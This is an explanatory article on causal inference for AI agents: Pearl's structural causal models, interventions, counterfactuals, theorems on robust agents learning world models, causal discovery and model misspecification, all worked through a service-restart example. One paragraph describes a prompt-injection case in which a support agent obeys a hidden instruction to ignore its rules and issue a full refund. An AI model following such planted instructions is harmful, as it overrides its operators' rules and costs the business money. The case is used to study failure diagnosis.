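# Causal models, counterfactual reasoning and root-cause analysis in AI agents: what they add to safety and where they fail

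## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Causal inference is the study of how to establish causes and effects from data and assumptions about how the data arose. It addresses questions such as how a drug affects recovery, how a price rise affects sales, and whether a failure would have happened if someone had decided differently. Ordinary statistics describes how quantities vary together while conditions stay the same. An action changes the conditions, so predicting its effect requires further information, which is usually written down as a causal model. These tools were developed in genetics, econometrics, epidemiology and computer science. Developers of AI agents now use them because agents act on live systems, and people need to predict what those actions will do and find out why a run went wrong.

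### Agents and their runs

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by choosing actions, such as calling a software tool, and reading the results. Most current agents are built around a large language model. A program called the harness feeds the model data and carries out the actions it picks. The trajectory is the full record of a run, with every message, action and tool result in order.

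Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anyone looking for the cause of a failure needs this distinction because the agent's closing message is part of the trajectory and may be false.

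Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a run as a chain:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

The agent chooses each action aₖ based on its state sₖ, which consists of its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the messages so far. The result oₖ is what the tool returns, and y is the outcome's score, between 0 and 1. For example, an agent that maintains a web service might start with a state containing its instructions and the latest load figures. Its first action might be to query the error logs, and the result would be the logs themselves. Its next action might be to restart the service, and y would record whether the service stayed up.

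The language model draws each action from a probability distribution, so the same state can lead to a restart on one run and another query on the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. One trajectory is therefore weak evidence of how the agent usually behaves.

The agent also sees only part of the environment's state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent acts, the action affects the environment's hidden state, and the agent receives a partial observation. The maintenance agent may read processor load and error counts but never see the memory leak causing them.

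### Structural causal models

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the framework that most of this work uses. Its central object is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components: a set U of background variables whose causes lie outside the model, a set V of variables that the model explains, one function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. Each function has the form

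vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes inside the model and uᵢ for its noise, that is, everything relevant that the modeller left out.

An algebraic equation does not show which variable is the cause. Suppose the severity y of a symptom depends on the severity x of a disease, so that y = βx + u. The equation can be rewritten as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as though the symptom produced the disease. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, traces the remedy to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in the 1920s paired his equations with a diagram in which arrows ran from causes to effects. Such a diagram is now called a causal graph. Its strong assumptions are the missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable has no direct influence on another, while including it means only that an influence is possible, and data can still show that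 influence to be tiny.

A small model with three variables is enough for the maintenance agent: load (high or low), restart (yes or no) and outage (yes or no). Load depends only on noise, such as what customers happen to be doing. Restart depends on load and noise. Outage depends on load, restart and noise. The graph has arrows from load to restart, from load to outage, and from restart to outage.

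To be useful, the model also needs each function to stay the same when someone changes another. If an operator takes the restart decision away from the agent, load must keep arriving as before, and the service must respond to a restart as it did when the agent ordered it. This assumption can fail in a real data centre. Engineers who learn that a service now restarts every hour may route traffic elsewhere, which changes the function for load.

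### Association and intervention

Suppose high-load and low-load periods are equally common, and the agent restarts the service in 80% of high-load periods and 20% of low-load periods. Over 1,000 periods, its logs would contain the following.

| Load | Restart | Periods | Outages | Outage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 400 | 160 | 0.4 |
| High | No | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Low | Yes | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
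| Low | No | 400 | 80 | 0.2 |

A restart goes with a lower outage rate at both high load (0.4 against 0.6) and low load (0.1 against 0.2). But restarts look harmful to an analyst who ignores load, because there were 170 outages in the 500 periods with a restart, a rate of 0.34, and 140 in the 500 without one, a rate of 0.28. Statisticians noticed reversals of this kind more than a century ago and now call them Simpson's paradox.

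The reversal occurs because the agent restarts mostly when load is high, and high load causes outages whatever the agent does. The periods with restarts were therefore already more prone to outages. Load is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect and so creates a misleading correlation between them.

The figures 0.34 and 0.28 are associations. In Pearl's notation they are P(outage | restart) and P(outage | no restart), the probabilities of an outage given that a restart was or was not observed. An engineer who comes on shift, learns that the agent has just restarted the service and knows nothing about load should expect an outage with probability 0.34. But these figures are not enough to decide whether to order a restart.

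That is a question about an intervention, which Pearl writes with the operator do(). To calculate the effect of do(restart), one deletes the function that normally decides restarts, puts the constant "yes" in its place, and leaves every other function alone. In the graph, this removes the arrow from load to restart. Load then no longer affects who gets restarted, and the two kinds of period count according to how common they are:

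P(outage | do(restart)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

P(outage | do(no restart)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

Restarts lower the outage rate by 15 percentage points. The calculation for the logs used the same four rates but different weights, because 80% of the restarted periods had high load and 80% of the others had low load. Under the agent's present habit, the service fails in 31% of periods. If the agent relied on the comparison in the logs and stopped restarting, that would rise to 40%, whereas always restarting would lower it to 25%.

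The weighting is an instance of a general formula. When the noise terms are independent of one another and the graph has no loops, Pearl shows that it is enough to measure the direct causes T of the variable one intends to set:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₜ P(y | t, x) P(t)

Apart from noise, load is the only direct cause of a restart here. If the logs had not recorded load, the 0.25 could not be calculated from any number of them. A quantity is identifiable when the available data and assumptions fix it to a single value, and the effect of a restart is not identifiable without a record of load.

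An experiment would give the same estimates with fewer assumptions. If the operator decided each restart by coin flip, load could not influence the decision, and the two observed rates would settle near 0.25 and 0.40 without adjustment. The formula is useful in the common situation where operators are unwilling to randomize restarts on a live service.

Pearl (2018), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, works through a graph of the same shape, with gender in place of load, a drug in place of the restart and recovery in place of the outage. An arrow connects every pair of variables, so no pattern in the data could contradict the graph. The formula's estimate therefore depends entirely on the assumptions, above all that nothing else influences both treatment and result. A large log file makes the four rates in the table more precise but provides no evidence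 for that assumption.

The idea of representing an intervention by changing an equation is older than Pearl's work. Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to econometrics papers from the 1940s and 1950s by Trygve Haavelmo, Jacob Marschak and Herbert Simon, and note that Robert Strotz and Herman Wold spoke of "wiping out" an equation in 1960. Pearl has credited the step from equations to graphs to a slide that Peter Spirtes showed at a 1991 congress in Uppsala, which illustrated how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable. Pearl's contribution was to combine the equations, graphs and probabilities in one theory, with rules for deciding which questions can be answered from given data.

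### Counterfactuals

Questions about interventions concern what will happen, on average, if somebody acts, such as whether restarts would reduce outages. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in one past case had something been different. For example, if a service went down on Tuesday after a restart, we might ask whether it would have stayed up without one, and evidence about Tuesday bears on the answer.

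Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a procedure in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. A second toy model shows the arithmetic. Say that the response time of the service in milliseconds is

response time = 100 + 50 × restart + noise

where restart is 1 if the agent has just restarted the service and 0 otherwise. (A freshly restarted service is often slow at first, because its caches are empty.) One request, shortly after a restart, took 180 milliseconds. How long would it have taken without the restart?

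1. Abduction: use what happened to recover the noise. Since 180 = 100 + 50 + noise, the noise was 30.
2. Action: change the model as for an intervention, by setting restart to 0.
3. Prediction: recompute with the recovered noise. The result is 100 + 0 + 30 = 130 milliseconds.

If the noise averages zero, the mean response time under the intervention do(no restart) is 100 milliseconds. The counterfactual response time for this request is 130 milliseconds, because something else, perhaps a large file, also slowed it and would still have been there without the restart. The restart accounts for 50 of the 80 milliseconds above the baseline, and the noise for the other 30. Most blame for a single event depends on this kind of counterfactual, which carries the circumstances of the actual case over into the imagined one.

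The noise had one exact value because the model is linear and its coefficients are known. With other kinds of function, several answers may fit the evidence. Even when the answer is unique, finding it can be computationally demanding, because abduction in a large model requires a probability distribution over all the background variables at once. A common workaround is to build a second copy of the model for the imagined world and have both copies share the same noise. In *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, Habib, Belle and He (2026) instead rewrite the single model, and report inference times about 35% shorter than with the two-copy model.

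A drug's average effect can differ from its effect on particular patients. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which physicians give a drug mainly to patients with a certain symptom. Treated patients survive more often than untreated ones (74% against 32%), yet giving the drug to everybody would lower survival, because it harms people who lack a natural resistance to the disease. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug, while about 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died. So the physicians were choosing well case by case, even though the drug would do harm as a general policy. No trial could have measured those two percentages directly, since nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

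Pearl's ladder of causation is a hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual. A complete structural causal model determines the answers to questions at all three levels. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all models, observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions, and observations and experiments together do not determine counterfactuals. To answer questions at a higher level than their data, investigators have to add assumptions about the mechanism, usually as a causal graph. Even then, a counterfactual calculation is not enough to assign responsibility, since several events may each have mattered and choosing one as the actual cause requires a separate definition.

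### Three uses in AI agents

The most direct use of a causal model is to compare actions before taking one, by estimating P(outcome | do(action)) for each. Pearl's rule for rational choice is to weight the value of each outcome by its probability under the intervention and take the action with the highest total. Suppose an outage carries a loss of 100 units and a restart a loss of 5. With the interventional figures from the restart example, the expected loss is 30 for restarting and 40 for holding back. The associations in the logs give 39 and 28 instead, so an agent relying on them would wrongly hold back. The idea that a mind might try out actions on an internal model goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. The Shanghai team cite him as the ancestor of today's world models, the internal simulators that agents use to predict how an environment will respond.

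In diagnosis, an agent applies the same reasoning to another system that has broken, such as a web service or a factory line, and it can often intervene as well as observe. *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests agents built on language models in simulated worlds whose causal structure they cannot see. In one of its two parts, the agent must choose experiments to diagnose a failing system, then recommend a fix that works when judged by the system's true objective. The benchmark tracks whether the agent tested a variable that matters, moved it in the helpful direction, and found the right dose or combination.

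When we explain an agent's own run, the agent is the system under study. Shah describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The call to the refund tool did the damage, but the agent had already made the decision, so repairing the tool call would have fixed the wrong thing. Shah treats the whole trajectory as a structural causal model, in which the language model's choice at each step is one of the mechanisms. To test a step, the method intervenes on it and reruns the agent from there many times, sampling the later steps afresh. This estimates how much the intervention changes the probability of a bad outcome, whereas Pearl's three steps would first recover the noise of the original run and hold it fixed.

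## Where an agent's causal model comes from

An agent needs a causal model to compare actions, diagnose a broken system or explain a failed run, but it rarely starts with a correct one. Training may produce a model that is only implicit in the agent's behaviour. An algorithm may estimate one from data, a language model may write one from general knowledge, or an engineer may copy one from the system's documentation. Models from these sources go wrong in different ways.

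### Learned implicitly through training

An agent can behave as if it had a causal model even though nobody gave it one. Suppose the maintenance agent must decide whether to page an engineer, and it still makes good decisions after the operator doubles the traffic, switches off a cache and moves the service to slower machines. It has presumably learned in training how traffic, caching and machine speed affect outages. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a theorem that formalizes this intuition in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

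The agent chooses a decision to maximize expected utility, which depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is how much less expected utility it gets than it would under the best possible policy (a rule for choosing actions). A distribution shift is an intervention on the environment, such as a change in traffic. If the regret stays within a bound δ across a large enough set of shifts, the agent's decisions alone determine an approximate causal model, both the graph and the probabilities, of everything upstream of the utility. The model is exact when δ = 0.

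The set of shifts has to be very large, covering every change that fixes or remaps a variable's value without reference to the other variables, and every random mixture of such changes. The agent receives a description of the shift but no retraining. Its decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the utility, so paging an engineer qualifies but restarting the service does not. The best decision must also depend on the environment, because an agent with one action that is always best doesn't need to know anything about the environment. Whoever reconstructs the model must already have the utility function and a list of the relevant variables that includes all their common causes.

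The proof derives the causal model from the points where the agent's decision changes. Suppose paging an engineer incurs a loss of 10 units whatever happens, and an outage with no engineer on hand incurs a loss of 100. The agent decides whether to page before it knows whether an outage will occur. The operator announces that it will force load high and flip a weighted coin. With probability q it will let events run, and otherwise it will prevent any outage. If high load causes an outage with probability 0.6, not paging has an expected loss of 60q, so an optimal agent pages once q exceeds 1/6.

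An observer who does not know the 0.6 can vary q, see the decision switch at 1/6, and solve 100 × p × 1/6 = 10 to get p = 0.6. When load is forced low, the decision switches at 1/2, which gives p = 0.2. The two probabilities differ, so load influences outages. The full proof repeats this step, starting with the variables that directly affect the utility and working back through their causes.

An observer can estimate the probabilities less precisely from an imperfect agent's switching points. If the agent may lose up to 2 units of expected utility, it can choose either action whenever the two costs are within 2 of each other, and the observer's estimate for high load could fall anywhere between 0.5 and 0.75. The estimate for low load would still lie between 0.17 and 0.25, so the observer can still infer the arrow from load to outage. With a regret of 5, a switch at q = 1/4 would be compatible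 with both probabilities, and the observer could no longer be sure that load matters. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret for small regrets, and that the recovered graph may omit weak arrows.

They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for any utility defined on the same variables. An agent that performs well under many distribution shifts while pursuing one objective has therefore learned what it would need to pursue a different one.

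#### Goals instead of shifts

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced shifts in the environment with a range of goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the state fully, and every state is reachable from every other. That last condition rules out irreversible acts such as deleting the only copy of a database. The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, and the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then fix the probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action, with an error of at most

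√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This method also relies on a switch in the agent's choice. The observer asks the agent to achieve either "at most k successes in n attempts" or "more than k", and the agent must commit to one with its first action. The observer then infers how often an attempt succeeds from the value of k at which the choice switches.

For a transition with probability 0.2 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the formula allows an error of about 0.20 at n = 10 and 0.085 at n = 50. For a transition with probability 0.01, it allows an error of 0.02 at n = 50, which is twice the probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard without learning that a rare event can happen, which is a serious gap if the event is a disaster.

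In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

Narrow agents need to know much less about their environment. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that cares only about the next state reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. An optimal policy for a single goal does carry some information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) puts the amount at n log m bits for n states and m actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to determine the environment's 1,900 free transition probabilities.

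An agent that can achieve every goal may still lack some causal knowledge. If two variables change within the same time step, the transition probabilities usually do not show which one influences the other. The agent can plan without knowing this, but it needs to know it to cope with shifts in its environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

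#### Extensions and objections

Later work has relaxed most of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the 2024 theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, so it covers the restart decision. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that randomize their choices and see only part of the state, although a randomizing agent's choices yield a less accurate model.

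*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to have low regret only on average, and shows that a gap remains between predicting the effects of interventions and answering counterfactual questions. An agent could be excellent at choosing restarts and still be unable to tell whether a particular outage would have happened without one.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the 2024 theorem gives the agent a description of each intervention, whereas a real agent has to detect changes through its own observations. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. If the same alert calls for a restart in one data centre and for leaving the service alone in another, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something in its memory that distinguishes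 them when the alert arrives. Recovering the transition probabilities from that memory also requires assuming that the memory can predict how well the agent would do on a family of test goals.

The post also objects that the theorem concerns behaviour, while "world model" suggests a component inside the agent that the agent consults. Richens and colleagues accept this limit for their own theorem, which proves that the policy encodes a model but leaves open whether the agent plans with it. This seriously restricts the theorems' use for oversight. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls an AI system legible to the extent that people can understand how it represents concepts internally, and these theorems don't make an agent legible. An overseer would have to extract the model through thousands of hypothetical questions, and could trust the answers only if the agent's regret really was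 low.

The theorems also don't establish that present language models satisfy the premise. Agent benchmarks usually score success on a fixed set of tasks, whereas the premise covers every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), the parts of a world model in current agents are scattered across prompts, model weights, stored documents, tools and control code, where they are hard to inspect or update.

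*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a world model fitted to records of other people's actions can learn associations instead of effects. One trained on the logs in the restart example would learn the misleading 0.34. Richens and Everitt conclude more generally that no training method can produce a robust agent if the training data do not identify the causal model.

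### Estimated from data by causal discovery

Causal discovery algorithms try to recover the causal graph from data. Many of them rely on conditional-independence tests, which check whether two variables remain associated among cases where a third has the same value. Suppose the queue of waiting requests is long in 80% of high-load periods and 20% of low-load periods. Whatever the load, responses are slow in 90% of periods with a long queue and 10% of those with a short one. Responses are then slow in 74% of high-load periods and 26% of low-load periods, so load and response time are associated. But once the queue length is known, also knowing the load doesn't help predict response time, so the algorithm drops the direct arrow between them.

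The remaining links could form the chain load → queue → response time. They could also form the reverse chain. A slow disk may delay responses, so that requests pile up and impatient clients send them again, which raises the load. Both chains imply the same independence and can produce exactly the same data, because for any X, Y and Z

P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y) = P(z) P(y | z) P(x | y)

whenever X and Z are independent given Y. A third graph, in which the queue influences both load and response time, fits equally well. Yet the graphs give different advice. If an engineer adds workers to keep the queue short, the first chain predicts that slow periods fall from 50% to 10%, and the reverse chain predicts no change.

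Of the causal patterns that link X and Z only through Y, X → Y ← Z is the only one that independence tests can distinguish from the others. In this pattern, X and Z are independent overall but become associated among cases with the same Y. If a crash can come from a full disk or an expired certificate, the two causes may be unrelated overall, but among crashes, ruling out one makes the other more likely. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed in 1990 that two graphs without causal loops imply the same independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same X → Y ← Z patterns in which X and Z have no direct link. Such graphs form an equivalence class, and independence tests cannot distinguish between its members.

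The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991, turns these facts into a procedure:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent, or become independent given some set of their neighbours.
3. Look for triples X – Y – Z without a link between X and Z. If the set that separated X from Z did not contain Y, point both arrows at Y.
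4. Point any further arrows that must go one way to avoid a loop or a new pattern of the kind in step 3.

Links that remain undirected are those whose direction varies within the equivalence class.

With unlimited data, the algorithm is correct if there are no hidden common causes and every independence in the data reflects a missing path in the graph. Engineered systems often violate the second condition. If an autoscaler keeps response time steady by adding servers whenever load rises, load and response time look unrelated, and the algorithm wrongly removes the arrow between them. With limited data, the algorithm can also remove an arrow because a test misses a weak dependence.

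An agent's presence also makes causal discovery harder. Many discovery algorithms assume that each mechanism stays the same when another one changes. Richens and Everitt point out that this amounts to assuming that no agents took part in generating the data. For example, an agent may learn that restarts help after an upgrade, and so restart the service more often. Its own mechanism has then changed in response to a change in the service.

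Extra assumptions or experiments can settle the directions that independence tests leave open. If the effect is a nonlinear function of the cause plus independent noise, usually only one direction fits the data. Time order helps when the records are detailed enough to show which variable changed first. Changing the queue length from outside would distinguish all three graphs in the example, because only response time would change under the first chain, only load under the reverse chain, and both under the third graph.

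### Written by a language model

A language model can propose a causal graph from only a list of variable names. Because its training text contains many statements about causes, it can suggest directions that the data don't settle, for instance that rain affects traffic and not the other way round. It can also suggest a confounder that nobody recorded.

A common method is to ask a language model about each pair of variables in turn, so the accuracy of the causal graph depends on the accuracy of each judgement. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) surveys how well models judge whether one event in a passage caused another. This is indirect evidence about graphs, because a passage supplies information that a list of variables does not.

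Their survey describes errors in both directions. In a 2023 evaluation, GPT models often reported causes where none existed, possibly because writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but seldom mention that two events are unrelated. In work from 2026, this tendency was stronger in models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and misleading statements added to the input sharply reduced accuracy. Qwen models, by contrast, often inferred no cause even when the passage contained enough evidence for one. In a 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek, GPT, Claude and other models were highly accurate on short passages with simple questions, but much less accurate when they had to rate the strength of several causes in a long text.

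The strongest current models are newer than those in the 2023 and 2025 evaluations and probably make fewer mistakes. But small error rates add up in a graph, because even twenty variables form 190 pairs. Suppose 30 of those pairs have a direct causal link and a model judges each pair correctly 90% of the time. It would find 27 of the links, miss 3 and add 16 false ones, so more than a third of the links in its graph would be wrong. At 97% accuracy, about one in seven would still be wrong. Asking about pairs also doesn't separate direct causes from indirect ones. In the queue example, the correct answer to "Does high load cause slow responses?" is yes, although load affects response time only through the queue.

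Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out a direct effect. A model that proposes too many causes is therefore often safer for drafting the graph than one that proposes too few, as long as the arrows point the right way and the operator has recorded the extra variables that must be adjusted for in a denser graph.

A model's test results on familiar subjects may not carry over to a private system. Zhao and colleagues note that most benchmarks draw on news, Wikipedia or general world knowledge, which a model may have seen in training. No public text describes how one company's billing service behaves when its cache fails, so a model can only infer what is typical of such services.

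### Taken from documentation

Engineers often already have a service-call graph, which looks like a causal graph. It has an arrow from one service to another whenever the first sends requests to the second. In an online shop, for example, the storefront might call a checkout service, which calls a payments database. The graph comes from design documents or from request traces in the system's telemetry (the metrics, logs and traces that running software records about itself).

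The arrows in a call graph show which service calls which, but effects can travel either way along a call. Suppose a storefront calls a checkout service, which calls a database. If the database slows down, checkout slows down and then the storefront does, so the delay moves against the arrows. If customers flood the storefront, the extra load moves along the arrows. A causal model's nodes are variables rather than programs, so one arrow in the call graph can stand for two causal arrows: one from the database's response time to checkout's, and one from checkout's request rate to the database's.

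A call graph also leaves out influences that do not travel through calls. Two services that never call each other may share a machine, and one can use up the memory the other needs. A faulty configuration file may be the common cause of failures in ten services. Some calls that the graph does include have little effect on the caller, for instance when the caller can use a stored copy of the answer.

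Retries create a loop in a causal graph. A slow database makes checkout repeat its requests, and the extra load slows the database further. The usual remedy is to give each variable a separate copy for each moment, so that response time at noon affects load a second later and the graph has no loop. A call graph contains neither this timing nor probabilities, but methods for ranking the possible causes of a software incident often start from one because it narrows the search.

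### What each source can be trusted for

| Source | Direction of an arrow | Absence of an arrow | Strength of an effect | Readable by an overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit in a trained agent | Yes, if the agent copes with a wide range of shifts | Unreliable for weak effects, which regret hides | Approximate, with an error that grows with regret | Only after extensive querying |
| Causal discovery from data | Often undetermined without experiments or further assumptions | Good with ample data, no hidden common causes and no cancelling effects | Can be estimated once the graph is settled | Yes |
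| Language model | Plausible for familiar variables | Weak, since models both invent and overlook causes | Poor in complex cases | Yes, including the model's stated reasons |
| Call graph or other documentation | Shows the direction of calls only | Covers calls only, and only if up to date | None | Yes |

The sources can fill one another's gaps. In the queue example, the documentation would show that clients send requests directly to the service. A language model might suggest that clients retry after slow responses, which would be a reason to consider the reverse chain. The logs would show that load and response time are unrelated at any given queue length. Adding workers during randomly chosen hours would show whether a shorter queue speeds up responses, even if the other sources had missed a common cause.

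## How a wrong causal model gives wrong answers

A causal model is misspecified when it doesn't match the real system. In the restart example, a correct model shows that restarting lowers the outage rate from 0.40 to 0.25. Errors in the model can hide that benefit, exaggerate it or make restarting look harmful, and the agent often can't detect these errors from its logs.

### A missing confounder

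Suppose nobody recorded load. The agent sees only that outages occurred in 34% of periods with a restart and 28% of those without, a risk ratio of 0.34/0.28 ≈ 1.21. It concludes that restarts cause outages.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, simulated patients with sepsis, a fifth of whom had diabetes. They removed diabetes and glucose from the records of 1,000 patients, then trained a new treatment policy on those records. Standard methods for evaluating a policy from past records rated the new policy above the one that had produced the records, but it did worse in the simulator. Dangerous glucose levels were rare, so the learned model predicted that patients whose other vital signs were normal would go home once treatment stopped. As a result, the policy stopped treating some patients whose glucose was dangerously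 low.

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a finding. Suppose restarts have no effect, and some hidden condition multiplies the outage rate by b and is a times as common in periods with a restart as in periods without. The apparent risk ratio is largest when every restarted period has the condition and a fraction 1/a of the others do. It then equals

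b / (b/a + 1 − 1/a) = ab / (a + b − 1)

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, prove that no confounder or group of confounders with these two ratios can inflate a risk ratio by more than this factor. Setting a = b and solving for the value that produces the observed risk ratio RR gives a threshold that VanderWeele and Ding later named the E-value:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.214 + √(1.214 × 0.214) ≈ 1.72

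A confounder with both ratios at 1.72 could therefore account for the whole apparent harm. If a confounder's link to restarts (a) is only 1.3, its link to outages (b) must be at least 4.25 to do the same.

Load is well above the threshold. It was high in 80% of periods with a restart and 20% of those without, so a = 4. High load multiplies the outage rate by 4 in periods with a restart and by 3 in the others, and the method uses the larger figure. The factor is then 16/7 ≈ 2.29, and dividing 1.21 by it gives 0.53. A confounder as strong as load could therefore make a real benefit look like the harm observed. That happened here, since the true risk ratio is 0.25/0.40 ≈ 0.63.

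The E-value is not evidence that such a confounder exists. Someone who knows the system has to judge whether a confounder of strength 1.72 is plausible, and that is a low threshold for a busy web service. The method suits this kind of outcome because it works best for yes-or-no outcomes on the risk-ratio scale, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). It covers only unmeasured confounding, and a model can be wrong in several other ways.

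### A reversed arrow

Suppose the agent performs restarts in response to load, but its graph has an arrow from restart to load. The mistake is plausible because a restart can also raise load when the disconnected clients all reconnect at once. In this graph, load is one of the ways restarts cause outages, so the agent should not adjust for it. The correct calculation for the graph is then the raw comparison, 0.34 against 0.28, which makes restarts look harmful again even though the agent has complete records of load.

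Both graphs link every pair of variables, so both fit the four outage rates perfectly. Time stamps can identify the correct graph if they show that load was already high when the agent acted.

### Badly chosen variables

Agents usually have a sensor reading of a quantity when the causal model needs its true value. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mistaking a household air sensor's reading for the true smoke level during a wildfire.

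In the restart example, suppose the load monitor randomly reports the wrong level in 20% of periods. Each recorded level then includes periods from both true levels, so adjusting for recorded load removes only part of the confounding. The adjusted outage rates are 0.316 with a restart and 0.312 without, so restarting appears to have almost no effect when it actually lowers the outage rate by 15 percentage points.

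A variable can also lump different things together. If "restart" covers both an orderly restart and a forced kill, its average effect depends on how often the agent used each, and may not match the effect of either. Some methods learn the variables from raw data such as video, but the results are hard to check because the true variables are rarely known. *CausalVerse* (2025) therefore uses simulated scenes, where they are known. In at least one planner, relying on learned variables made the chosen actions less safe.

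### Selected data

Many organisations keep detailed records only of periods in which something happened. Suppose the archive includes only periods with a restart or an outage. It then holds 640 of the 1,000 periods, and every archived period without a restart had an outage. After adjusting for load, the outage rates are 0.25 with a restart and 1.00 without, so restarts seem to prevent five times as many outages as they really do.

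The archive creates this association because restarts and outages both affect whether it includes a period. This is the X → Y ← Z pattern from causal discovery, with inclusion in the archive as Y. Perfect records of load don't remove the association. The agent needs to know how many periods the archive left out and what happened in them.

### Wrong functions and outdated ones

A causal graph can be right while the functions attached to it are wrong. Suppose restarts lower the outage rate by 20 points at high load and 10 points at low load. A model that adds the effects of load and restart would estimate 15 points for both. If an outage loses 100 units and a restart loses 12, an agent using this model would restart every time, although at low load a restart saves only 10 units on average.

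Assuming the wrong form for causal effects also damages causal discovery. Li and colleagues found that LiNGAM, an algorithm designed for linear effects, did relatively well on linear data and relatively badly when effects had thresholds. Thresholds are common in computer systems. For example, a queue may cause no trouble until it is full.

Functions that were once right can also go out of date. Suppose an upgrade slows restarts, and the outage rate after a high-load restart doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Always restarting would now produce outages in 45% of periods, worse than never restarting. If the agent pools 400 old high-load restarts with 40 new ones, it estimates a rate of 0.44, which is below the 0.6 rate without a restart, so it keeps restarting. More old data would make the estimate worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* adds that rare, dangerous faults may never appear in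 a fixed training set.

### What perfect experiments leave open

Suppose the agent has avoided all these errors and knows the exact effect of every intervention. At high load, the outage rate is 0.4 with a restart and 0.6 without one. In one high-load period, the agent restarted the service and an outage followed. Did the restart cause the outage?

Each high-load period belongs to one of four groups, depending on what would happen with a restart and what would happen without one. Two very different models give the same outage rates:

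| High-load periods | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outage with or without a restart | 40% | 0% |
| Outage only with a restart | 0% | 40% |
| Outage only without a restart | 20% | 60% |
| No outage either way | 40% | 0% |
| *Outage rate with a restart* | *0.4* | *0.4* |
| *Outage rate without a restart* | *0.6* | *0.6* |

In model A, the outage would have happened even without this restart, so the probability that the restart caused it is 0. In model B, that probability is 1. No experiment can distinguish the models, because each period happens only once and no one can observe it both with and without a restart.

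Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity: the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did occur. The limits on it follow from simple arithmetic. Write p₁ for the outage rate with a restart, p₀ for the rate without, and d for the share of periods that would have an outage either way. The share with an outage only after a restart is p₁ − d, so the probability of necessity is (p₁ − d)/p₁. No group can have a negative share. Hence d is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₀, and at least p₁ + p₀ − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. Substituting these limits gives

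max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

With rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the bounds are 0 and 1. They assume that nothing else confounds restarts and outages at a given load. Tian and Pearl show that the bounds are sharp, meaning no method can narrow them without further data or assumptions.

The bounds can be more informative. If a high-load period without a restart ended in an outage, the probability that a restart would have prevented it is between 1/3 and 1. At low load, it is between 1/2 and 1.

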